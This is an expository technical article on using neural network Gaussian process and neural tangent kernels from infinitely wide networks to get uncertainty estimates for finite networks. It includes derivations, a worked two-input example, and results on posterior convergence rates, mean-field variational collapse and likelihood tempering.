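# Infinite-width kernels as a source of uncertainty estimates for finite neural networks

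## From a wide network to a kernel, and from a kernel to error bars

A neural network is a function with many parameters, mostly weights, that training adjusts until the outputs match the labels of a set of examples. The trained network returns a prediction for any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, with no indication of how far to trust it. The textbook remedy is a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. The more the networks that are plausible under this distribution disagree about a prediction, the more uncertain it is. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for networks of ordinary size. It becomes easy when every layer is infinitely wide, because the network then becomes a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with exact formulas for predictions and error bars. The architecture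 enters those formulas only through the kernel, a function of two inputs.

The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, $K$, describes wide networks with random weights, and therefore the Bayesian prior. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), $\Theta$, describes how wide networks change under gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the error. Researchers compute these kernels for an infinite network and use the resulting error bars for a finite one. How well this approximation works depends on how the formulas are derived.

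### The posterior over networks

A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$ over the weight vector $w$, usually independent Gaussians. Given a dataset $D$ of $N$ inputs with labels, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, and predictions of a new label $t$ at an input $x$ average over that posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(w)\,p(D\mid w)}{\int p(w')\,p(D\mid w')\,dw'},\qquad p(t\mid x,D)=\int p(t\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

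The second expression is the posterior predictive distribution. Part of its spread comes from observation noise, which is random error in the labels with variance $\lambda$. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function and would shrink with more data. Networks with high posterior probability tend to agree near the training inputs but can differ a great deal far from them.

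The integrals are hard to compute. A network for 784-pixel images with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs has about 2.8 million weights, so each integral has about 2.8 million dimensions. The integrals have no closed form because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights. The posterior also has a great many separate peaks, in part because renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022) write in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* that such posteriors challenge even the most sophisticated Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which explore a distribution by a long random walk. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) also point to heavy computation and a dependence on approximations in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*.

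Mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation, can go badly wrong. It fits a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent of the others. Juengermann and colleagues cite a result by Coker and colleagues that, in the infinite-width limit, the method's average prediction tends to zero at every input, regardless of the data. Coker and colleagues proved this for one activation function and saw the same thing in experiments with two more.

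### Gaussian processes and their error bars

*Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*, a set of lecture slides by Grosse (2021), uses linear regression to show how we can avoid working with the weights. Let $f(x)=w\cdot\psi(x)$, where $\psi(x)$ is a fixed list of features of the input and $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $S$. The values of $f$ at any set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, with covariance $\psi(x)^\top S\,\psi(x')$ between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Once we have this covariance, we no longer need the weights, and we can also choose a different covariance function directly.

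A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions $f$ whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean function, which is always zero here, and its kernel $K(x,x')$, the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, specify it completely. The kernel must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of function values has negative variance.

Conditioning on data is then ordinary Gaussian algebra. Let $K_{XX}$ be the $N\times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and a test input $x_*$, and $y$ the vector of labels. The posterior of $f(x_*)$ is Gaussian with mean and variance

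$$\mu(x_*)=k_*^\top (K_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x_*)=K(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top (K_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The variance is the prior variance at $x_*$ minus the reduction due to the training inputs. It is epistemic, and a forecast of the next noisy label has variance $v+\lambda$. The labels $y$ do not appear in $v$, so for a given kernel and noise level the error bar depends only on where the data lie. Labels that the model fits poorly give the same error bar as labels it fits easily. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. Grosse puts the usual limit for exact kernel methods at a few thousand examples, although Juengermann and colleagues mention one group that used parallel graphics processors to reach a million.

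The posterior variance has a second description, which is often the more useful one. Suppose that we predict $f(x_*)$ by a weighted sum of the labels, $\sum_i a_i y_i$, with $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$ of variance $\lambda$. The error is $f(x_*)-\sum_i a_i f(x_i)-\sum_i a_i\varepsilon_i$. Write $K_{\text{joint}}$ for the $(N+1)\times(N+1)$ kernel matrix of the test input followed by the training inputs. The mean squared error, averaged over functions from the prior and over the noise, is a quadratic form in the weights, and its smallest value is the posterior variance:

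$$v(x_*)=\min_{a}\ \begin{pmatrix}1&-a^\top\end{pmatrix}K_{\text{joint}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-a\end{pmatrix}+\lambda\,|a|^2 .$$

We can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side, which gives $K(x_*,x_*)-2a^\top k_*+a^\top(K_{XX}+\lambda I)a$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is zero at $a=(K_{XX}+\lambda I)^{-1}k_*$. These are the weights in the formula for $\mu$, and substituting them into the expression gives the formula for $v$.

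It follows that any choice of $a$, however crude, gives an upper bound on $v$. Adding a training example can never raise $v$, because its weight could be set to zero, and more noise can never lower it. The argument uses only variances and covariances, so it also covers random functions that are not Gaussian, provided that the predictor is linear in the labels. The error bar $v$ is the expected squared error when the true function is drawn from the prior. If the kernel describes the wrong sort of function, the formula still gives a value for $v$, but that value may have little to do with the real error.

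### The kernel of a wide random network

Which kernel belongs to a neural network? Radford Neal answered this for networks with one hidden layer in his doctoral work in the 1990s. Take

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $m$ is the width, $\varphi$ is the activation function (the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies), and all the $v_j$ and all the entries of the $w_j$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Since $v_j$ has mean zero and is independent of $w_j$, the output has mean zero. In the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ the products of different neurons average to zero, and the $m$ remaining terms are equal, so

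$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\varphi(w\cdot x')\big].$$

The network's output is a sum of $m$ independent, identically distributed terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution becomes Gaussian as the width $m$ grows. By the multivariate version of the theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so in the limit the network is by definition a Gaussian process. Without the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the variance of the output would grow in proportion to the width.

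Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, carried the argument to any depth by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Each layer's inputs are then already Gaussian, with a known covariance, and the next covariance is an expectation over just two correlated Gaussian variables. The formulas are simplest with the conventions of Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*: no bias terms (the constants that a layer may add to its inputs), and an activation scaled so that $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(z)^2]=1$ for a standard Gaussian $z$. For the common rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,t)$, this means multiplying by $\sqrt2$. The recursion starts from $K^0(x,x')=x\cdot x'$ and continues with

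$$K^{\ell}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(u)\varphi(u')\big],\qquad \dot K^{\ell}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(u)\varphi'(u')\big],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^{\ell-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{\ell-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $K^{\ell-1}(x,x')$. The NNGP kernel of a network with $L$ hidden layers is $K^L$. The NNGP kernel itself does not need the derivative version $\dot K^\ell$, but the NTK will.

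The first of these expectations is the dual activation of $\varphi$. For some activations it has no closed form and calls for numerical integration, but for the scaled ReLU both expectations are elementary. If $\theta$ is the angle with $\cos\theta=K^{\ell-1}(x,x')/\sqrt{K^{\ell-1}(x,x)\,K^{\ell-1}(x',x')}$, then

$$K^\ell(x,x')=\frac{\sqrt{K^{\ell-1}(x,x)\,K^{\ell-1}(x',x')}}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),\qquad \dot K^\ell(x,x')=\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi}.$$

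Putting $K^L$ into the GP formulas gives the exact posterior predictive of an infinitely wide BNN for regression with Gaussian noise. This avoids integrating over millions of weights, but it requires solving a linear system with an $N\times N$ matrix.

### Training, linearisation and the tangent kernel

Most people do not sample networks from a posterior. They start from random weights and run gradient descent. To see what a wide network does under that procedure, let $w$ now stand for all the parameters together and write $f(x;w)$ for the output. With squared loss $\frac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, learning rate $\eta$ and very small steps, the chain rule gives the motion of the output at any input:

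$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \hat\Theta_t(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w_t)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w_t).$$

The function $\hat\Theta_t$ is the empirical NTK, the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. For a finite network, it depends on the random starting weights and changes during training, so the equation has no simple solution. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the infinite-width limit the kernel at initialisation converges to a deterministic function $\Theta$ and stays constant during training.

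For one hidden layer the limit takes two lines. The derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to an output weight $v_j$ is $\varphi(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$, and the inner product of these derivatives at two inputs is an average over neurons that tends to $K^1(x,x')$. The derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $v_j\varphi'(w_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt m$. Its inner product tends to $(x\cdot x')\,\dot K^1(x,x')$, because $v_j^2$ averages to one. Repeating the step layer by layer gives the general recursion, with $\Theta^0=K^0$:

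$$\Theta^{\ell}(x,x')=K^{\ell}(x,x')+\Theta^{\ell-1}(x,x')\,\dot K^{\ell}(x,x').$$

The first term comes from training the last layer, and the second from training all the layers below it. If gradient descent updates only the last layer, the tangent kernel is just $K$.

A constant kernel means that the network behaves like its linearised version, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights $w_0$,

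$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;w)=f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This model is linear in the parameters but still a nonlinear function of the input. Under squared loss its training has an exact solution. If training runs to the end, and if the matrix $\Theta_{XX}$ is invertible, the prediction at $x_*$ is

$$f_\infty(x_*)=f_0(x_*)+\Theta_{*X}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network and $\Theta_{*X}$ is the row of values $\Theta(x_*,x_i)$. Apart from the terms in $f_0$, this is the GP posterior mean with $\Theta$ in place of $K$ and no noise. The only randomness left is $f_0$, and its covariance is $K$, so the scatter among separately trained wide networks mixes the two kernels and is not in general a Bayesian posterior variance. A separate construction, the NTK-GP posterior, puts $\Theta$ in place of $K$ in the formulas for both mean and variance.

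The kernel of a wide network barely changes during training because each weight vector moves so little. In the one-hidden-layer network, the gradient with respect to each $w_j$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so a finite amount of training shifts each $w_j$ by about that much. This changes neuron $j$'s share of the output by order $1/\sqrt m\times1/\sqrt m=1/m$. These changes are coordinated, so across $m$ neurons they add up to a change of order one in the output, which is enough to fit the labels. The kernel is an average over neurons of quantities that each change by only about $1/\sqrt m$, so it changes by at most about that much.

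Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved this for networks with equally wide hidden layers in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta_{XX}$ is positive and the learning rate is below a threshold determined by the eigenvalues, then with high probability the gap between the network and its linearised version and the drift of the empirical kernel both stay of order $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training. In their experiments with a three-hidden-layer ReLU network, trained for $2^{17}$ steps on 128 images of handwritten digits, the drift fell faster with width than the bound, at a rate closer to $1/m$.

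The larger discrepancy at finite width, between the empirical kernel of one random network and the limit $\Theta$, is present before training begins and shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$. So for a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and 256 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the network's own initial kernel predicted training better than $\Theta$ did. The agreement improved with more width and worsened with more data. But a kernel that predicts training better may still classify less accurately. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, kernels that Arora and colleagues built from the gradients of random convolutional networks with 128 channels could be about five points less accurate than the exact infinite-width kernel.

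Explicit guarantees require very wide networks. For ReLU networks with $L$ hidden layers, Arora and colleagues proved that a width of order $(L^6/\epsilon^4)\log(L/\delta)$ is enough to bring the initial kernel within $(L+1)\epsilon$ of $\Theta$ with probability $1-\delta$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the factor $1/\epsilon^4$ is 10,000. This width is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, and the experiments suggest that much narrower networks can come close. But the width required by their companion theorem on fully trained networks also grows with the number of training examples, which is consistent with the effect of dataset size that Lee and colleagues measured in 2019.

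### Scaling decides whether the kernel is fixed

These results depend on how the size of the weights and the learning rate change as the network widens, not on width alone. The formula for $f$ above, with its factor $1/\sqrt m$ and a learning rate independent of $m$, is the NTK parametrisation, which keeps the kernel fixed. If the factor is instead $1/m$ and the learning rate is multiplied by $m$, the gradient for $w_j$ is of order $1/m$, the step is of order one, and every neuron's response to the input changes appreciably however wide the layer is. This is called feature learning. For one hidden layer, this scaling is equivalent to the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which Yang and Hu (2020) proposed for networks of any depth in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. The standard parametrisation, the default in common software, has no factor in front of the sum and instead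 gives the weights an initial variance of $1/m$. Yang and Hu showed that its learning rate must shrink like $1/m$ to keep the outputs from blowing up, and that the infinite-width limit then has a fixed kernel again. They also proved that, within a broad family of scalings, excluding those that blow up or never change the function, every infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

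The theorem assumes a tanh activation or a smooth approximation to ReLU, and a training time that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight. One side of the extended classification is a nonlinear counterpart of the kernel regime. The dichotomy still allows finite networks in the standard parametrisation to learn features, as they plainly do. Results from Arora and colleagues give a rough measure of the accuracy lost by using a fixed kernel. The exact NTK of an 11-layer convolutional network classified 77.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 82.9% for the finite network of the same design.

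The choice of scaling affects whether the infinite-width limit can supply error bars. With the factor $1/m$, the untrained output is an average of many zero-mean terms, so it vanishes as the width grows. Yang and Hu showed that in any feature-learning limit in their family, the network's function is deterministic throughout training, which they call "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective". Different random starts all lead to the same function, so there is no spread for a kernel to describe. Error bars therefore come from the limit in which hidden features stay as they were at random initialisation, a condition that networks of ordinary width often break.

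### Two inputs at sixty degrees

A small example shows how the formulas fit together. The network has one hidden layer, the scaled ReLU $\varphi(t)=\sqrt2\,\max(0,t)$ and no bias. There is one training input $x_1$ with a noiseless label $y_1$, and one test input $x_*$. Both inputs have length one and the angle between them is 60 degrees, or $\pi/3$, so $x_1\cdot x_*=0.5$.

On the diagonal, $K(x_1,x_1)=K(x_*,x_*)=1$, by the choice of scale. Off the diagonal,

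$$K(x_1,x_*)=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sin\frac{\pi}{3}+\frac{2\pi}{3}\cdot\frac12\Big)=\frac{0.866+1.047}{\pi}=0.609.$$

The derivative kernel is $1$ on the diagonal and $(\pi-\pi/3)/\pi=0.667$ off it. The NTK is therefore $1+1\times1=2$ on the diagonal and $0.609+0.5\times0.667=0.942$ off it.

With a single training point the matrix inverse is just division. The NNGP posterior mean at $x_*$ is $0.609\,y_1$ and the variance is

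$$v=1-\frac{0.609^2}{1}=0.629.$$

One observation 60 degrees away removes a little over a third of the prior variance. The minimum-variance identity gives the same answer. The predictor $a\,y_1$ has mean squared error $1-2(0.609)a+a^2$. Ignoring the label ($a=0$) gives 1, copying it ($a=1$) gives 0.782, and the best weight, $a=0.609$, gives 0.629. Label noise of variance $\lambda=0.1$ would raise this minimum to $1-0.371/1.1=0.663$.

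If an infinitely wide network of this kind starts with zero output, training it by gradient descent gives the NTK prediction $(0.942/2)\,y_1=0.471\,y_1$. Relative to its diagonal, the NTK has a smaller value for the two inputs than the NNGP kernel does, so less of the label carries over.

The error bar depends on the architecture, including its depth, as well as on the data. Adding a hidden layer means applying the ReLU formula again to a pair of inputs with correlation 0.609. The off-diagonal $K$ rises to 0.684 and the posterior variance falls to 0.532, although the data are the same. Lee and colleagues noted in 2017 that for ReLU networks the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 as depth increases.

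At finite width, the kernel depends on the random draw of the hidden weights. At width $m$ the average $\frac1m\sum_j\varphi(w_j\cdot x)^2$, which tends to $K(x,x)=1$ as $m$ grows, has standard deviation $\sqrt{5/m}$ over these draws, or about 0.22 for 100 neurons and 0.07 for 1,000. Given the hidden weights, the prior over outputs is still exactly Gaussian, because the output weights are Gaussian. But since the kernel is now random, Bayesian updating can favour some kernels over others based on the labels.

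## Does a wide Bayesian network's posterior match the Gaussian process?

A finite network's Bayesian posterior is not exactly the NNGP posterior, because the network's kernel varies from one random draw to the next. The difference shrinks with width, but until 2020 the proofs covered only the prior. Neal had treated a single hidden layer, and Lee and colleagues had widened the layers one at a time. In 2018 Matthews and colleagues let all the layers widen together. Later papers have weakened the conditions. For a single hidden layer of width $m$, *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (de Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) requires only that the weights be independent with zero mean and finite variance, and that the variance of the output weights shrink like $1/m$.

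Neal also compared posteriors numerically, as did Matthews and colleagues, and both found good agreement. They tested only small problems because it is hard to tell whether an approximate sample from a BNN posterior is accurate. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved that the BNN posterior converges to the Gaussian process posterior and checked the result on exact samples.

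### Why the posterior follows the prior

Let $P_m$ be the distribution over functions that the weight prior gives a network of width $m$, and let $P$ be its Gaussian process limit. The convergence is weak convergence, which means that the average of $h(f)$ under $P_m$ tends to its average under $P$ for every bounded continuous function $h$. Write $\ell(f(X))$ for the likelihood, the probability (or density) of the observed labels given the network's outputs at the training inputs $X$. Bayes' rule reweights the prior by $\ell$, so the posterior average of $h$ is

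$$\mathbb{E}_{P_m}[h(f)\mid D]=\frac{1}{Z_m}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_m}\big[h(f)\,\ell(f(X))\big],\qquad Z_m=\mathbb{E}_{P_m}\big[\ell(f(X))\big].$$

If $\ell$ is bounded and continuous, then $h\,\ell$ is too, and weak convergence of the prior implies that the numerator converges and that $Z_m$ converges to a limit $Z$. If $Z$ is positive, the ratio converges to the posterior average under the Gaussian process.

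Besides convergence of the prior, the theorem requires only that the labels depend on the weights through the outputs at the training inputs alone, and that the likelihood be bounded, continuous and the same at every width. Regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\lambda>0$ and classification with softmax probabilities both meet these conditions. In classification the limit is not a Gaussian process, because the likelihood is not Gaussian, and it must be approximated. The theorem does not cover noise-free regression, whose likelihood is neither bounded nor continuous. The posterior mean and variance are averages of unbounded functions, so weak convergence alone does not guarantee that they converge. Hron and colleagues added a corollary showing that they do if the same averages converge under the prior.

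The convergence result assumes that the dataset stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, so it doesn't cover training sets that grow with the network, where the posterior can learn features.

In the NTK parametrisation, the posterior of any fixed, finite group of weights converges to its prior (the bias of the last layer is an exception), although the posterior over functions fits the data. Each weight's shift vanishes in the limit as the number of weights grows. Hron and colleagues worked this out for Bayesian linear regression with many features. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, does not shrink to zero between the posterior and the prior of all the weights together, because the data move the weights by a fixed total amount.

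### Exact samples by rejection

Rejection sampling draws weights from the prior and keeps each draw with a probability equal to its likelihood, scaled so that a perfect fit has probability one. With Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$, a network whose squared errors on the training set add up to $S$ is kept with probability $e^{-S/2\lambda}$. The kept networks are independent, exact draws from the posterior, so there is no random walk to check for convergence and no approximating family.

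The average acceptance probability is $Z_m$, the mean likelihood under the prior, which depends on how many labels the network must match and how precisely, not on the number of weights. For a single label of zero, a prior variance of 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, it is $\sqrt{0.01/1.01}$, or about 10%. Ten such labels at inputs with nearly independent outputs would reduce it to about one in ten billion. The method can therefore handle very wide networks, but only on very small datasets.

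Hron and colleagues used fully connected networks with three hidden layers, the error function (erf) as activation and noise variance 0.01. They drew two million networks from the prior at each of the widths 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 (more than two million weights per network at the largest), and accepted 3,187, 6,796, 8,348 and 8,596 of them respectively by rejection sampling. They compared the mean and covariance of the accepted networks at 100 evenly spaced test points between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ with the closed-form NNGP posterior, using the relative Frobenius distance. This is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, divided by the square root of the summed squared entries of the NNGP reference. The distance fell as the width grew, and at width 1,000 the plotted mean and error bars were indistinguishable from those of the NNGP. They remained clearly different from the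 predictions for networks trained by gradient descent, which involve the NTK.

Each acceptance rate also estimates $Z_m$, the constant in the proof. The rates are 0.16%, 0.34%, 0.42% and 0.43%. Most of the change happens below width 100, and the last increase is less than two standard errors. With about 8,600 samples, the estimated mean has an error of about 1% of the posterior standard deviation, so the test could not detect a smaller discrepancy. The experiment covers only one architecture on a toy problem, but there a network of width 100 already comes close to the Gaussian process posterior.

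### How fast the gap closes

The theorem gives no convergence rate, but later work has supplied several, often in total variation or 2-Wasserstein distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square gap that can be achieved by pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other, and it has the same units as the output.

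Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, proved that both distances between the prior and its limit are of order $1/m$ for fully connected networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights, at any finite set of inputs whose kernel matrix is invertible. This rate cannot be improved for the network's outputs. The posterior converges at the same rate if the likelihood is bounded and continuous.

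The rate is $1/m$ even though the random kernel of a finite network fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt m$. The network's prior is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each draw of the hidden weights, with covariances that vary around $K$. The errors from covariances that are too large and too small cancel to first order, so only the square of the fluctuation remains, which is about $1/m$. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network at a unit-length input, the fourth moment of the output is $3(1+5/m)$, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian, an excess of 5% at width 100 and 0.5% at width 1,000.

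A short calculation shows what the data do to this rate. Let $\ell_{\max}$ be the largest value of the likelihood and $p$ the finite network's posterior probability of some event $B$. The average of $(1_B-p)\,\ell$ under $P_m$ is zero by the definition of $p$, where $1_B$ equals one if $B$ occurs and zero otherwise. Hence

$$P(B\mid D)-p=\frac{1}{Z}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P-\mathbb{E}_{P_m}\Big)\big[(1_B-p)\,\ell\big],\qquad |P(B\mid D)-p|\le\frac{\ell_{\max}}{Z}\,d_{TV}(P_m,P),$$

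where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the priors at the training and test inputs together. The ratio $Z/\ell_{\max}$ is the limiting acceptance rate of the rejection sampler. In the experiment above it was about 0.43%, so the bound on the posterior is about 230 times the bound on the prior. More data and less noise both lower $Z$, which weakens the guarantee. It is an upper bound, and the real gap was evidently much smaller.

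The number of inputs matters for the prior too. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, examined a 2-Wasserstein bound of the form $C/\sqrt m$ for one hidden layer of width $m$. They found that $C$ grows like $\sqrt N$ for $N$ inputs if the smallest positive eigenvalue of the kernel matrix grows in proportion to $N$. The bound is then of order $\sqrt{N/m}$, so it is informative only when $m$ is much larger than $N$. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ gives an error per input that does not grow with $N$, which allowed them to bound the largest gap between the network and the Gaussian process over any closed, bounded set of inputs, again at rate $1/\sqrt m$. The eigenvalue condition holds for polynomial activations. It fails for activations whose kernel matrix is invertible for every set of distinct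 inputs, because crowding inputs together then pushes the smallest eigenvalue towards zero. No comparably fast rate over a general set of inputs is known for those activations.

Results for other architectures and for greater depth are weaker or newer. In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) obtained error bounds of order $1/\sqrt m$ for tensor programs, a formal language that can express most standard architectures. The constant depends on the set of inputs, but the bound does not give this dependence explicitly. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives rates for weights that need not be Gaussian, with explicit constants that allow the error to be tracked as depth grows along with width.

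Training adds time as a further variable. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, studied networks with one hidden layer that gradient descent has trained for a time $t$, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. They compared these networks with $G_t$, the Gaussian process (not a Bayesian posterior) that describes the scatter of infinitely wide networks after the same training time. At a single test input,

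$$\mathcal W_2^2\big(f_t(x),G_t(x)\big)\le r\left(\frac{a_1\log m}{\kappa^3\,m\,d}+\frac{a_2\,d\,(1+t^8)}{\kappa^{r}\,m^{r/4}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the input dimension, $\kappa$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta_{XX}$, $r\ge5$ a number that one may choose larger for wider networks, and $a_1,a_2$ constants. The factor $t^8$ comes from rare initialisations in which the network's own kernel is nearly singular. A large enough $r$ makes that term negligible if the training time grows no faster than a power of the width. The distance itself then shrinks like $\sqrt{\log m/m}$. That is slower than the $1/m$ for untrained networks, and Mosig García and colleagues expect that a better proof could narrow the difference. The theorem assumes a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU.

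Their simulations were small. In the first, they trained 100 sigmoid networks of width 700 and 100 of width 1,000 for 20,000 steps on two training points, and plotted them against the mean and 95% band of $G_t$ on the interval from $-10$ to $10$. The Gaussian process tracked the networks at both widths. In the second, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 on one training point, and the measured Wasserstein distance fell roughly as a power of the width. They estimate that with 10,000 networks per width, sampling noise would obscure the measurement beyond a width of about 650.

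### Mean-field inference loses the data

All the posterior results above concern exact Bayesian inference. Mean-field variational inference, with its independent Gaussian weights, instead chooses the distribution $q$ that maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO),

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log \ell(f(X))]-\mathrm{KL}(q,p),$$

where $p$ is the prior over weights. The expected log-likelihood rewards a good fit and the KL term penalises departure from the prior. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that in wide networks the error bars ignore the data as well as the mean prediction. For Gaussian noise, any depth and any odd activation with bounded slope, such as tanh or erf, the whole predictive distribution of the best $q$ converges to the NNGP prior, not to the NNGP posterior.

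One hidden layer is enough to see the mechanism. Under $q$ the output weight $v_j$ and the input weights $w_j$ of a neuron are independent, so the mean prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb{E}[v_j]\;\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w_j\cdot x)].$$

If $w_j$ has mean zero, an odd $\varphi$ averages to zero, so the second factor is nonzero only if $q$ shifts the mean of $w_j$. If the slope of $\varphi$ is at most one, the factor is at most the length of that shift times $|x|$. The KL term contains half the sum of all the squared shifts, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean prediction is at most $|x|\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)/\sqrt m$.

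The KL term cannot grow to compensate. The prior is itself one of the candidates for $q$, with a KL term of zero, so the best $q$ must have an ELBO at least as high. For Gaussian noise this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p)\le\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^N\big(y_i^2+K(x_i,x_i)\big),$$

which does not depend on the width. The mean prediction therefore vanishes like $1/\sqrt m$. A similar argument returns the variance to its prior value. Once the mean and variance agree with the prior's, departing from the prior no longer improves the fit, so the KL term itself goes to zero.

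The exact posterior avoids this because it correlates the weights. It can shift $v_j$ slightly up when $\varphi(w_j\cdot x_i)$ is positive and slightly down when it is negative, which is impossible if the weights are independent. Across $m$ neurons these shifts add up to a change of order one in the output, for a fixed total KL divergence from the prior.

Numerical bounds of this kind are loose. With two unit-length inputs, labels of $-1$ and $+1$, a prior variance of at most 1 and $\lambda=0.01$, the KL bound can be as high as 200, and the bound on the mean prediction falls below 1 only beyond a width of 40,000. For deep networks, Coker and colleagues' argument guarantees a return to the prior only when the width $m$ grows faster than $N^{L+1}$. In experiments, the collapse appeared at much smaller widths. On two observations labelled $-1$ and $+1$, the mean prediction was within about 0.01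 of the prior mean of zero at widths above 1,000. On two standard regression datasets and several synthetic ones, test error rose with width.

The theorem fails for ReLU, which is not odd. Shifting every output weight by $1/\sqrt m$ adds only $\frac12$ in total to the KL divergence and changes the mean prediction by $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w\cdot x)]$, which is positive and, without biases, depends only on the length of $x$. Coker and colleagues built a dataset that a mean-field ReLU network about four million neurons wide still fits well because of this shift. On their original two observations, the same kind of network stayed close to the prior. On their other datasets, it was often unclear whether ReLU networks were returning to the prior, but the fit always got worse with width.

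### Tempering recovers the mean or the variance

A common remedy is to give the data more weight by raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below one. This is equivalent to multiplying the KL term by $T$. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how fast $T$ must fall with width for linear networks with one hidden layer, on inputs rescaled so that their second-moment matrix is the identity.

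In the best mean-field solution, a single neuron produces the entire mean prediction, and every other neuron keeps its prior mean. The minimum KL penalty for one neuron to produce a prediction of a given size is proportional to $\sqrt m$. The gain in fit is at most proportional to the size of the prediction and does not depend on $m$, so it can outweigh the penalty only if $T$ falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$. The variance comes from all $m$ neurons, and the data affect each neuron's variance only through the ratio $1/(mT)$, which vanishes unless $T$ falls as fast as $1/m$. When $T$ falls that fast, the mean goes past the NNGP posterior mean and reaches the ordinary least-squares prediction.

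Zhang and Randrianarisoa tested this on 40 synthetic observations in two dimensions, at widths up to $2^{28}$, or about 268 million. The NNGP posterior at their test input has mean 1.026 and variance 0.25. The limits for the tempered solution are these:

| Temperature as width grows | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$ | 0 (prior) | 0.5 (prior) |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, best constant | 1.026 (NNGP) | 0.5 (prior) |
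| Between $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/m$ | 2.051 (least squares) | 0.5 (prior) |
| Proportional to $1/m$, best constant | 2.051 (least squares) | 0.25 (NNGP) |
| Falls faster than $1/m$ | 2.051 (least squares) | 0 |

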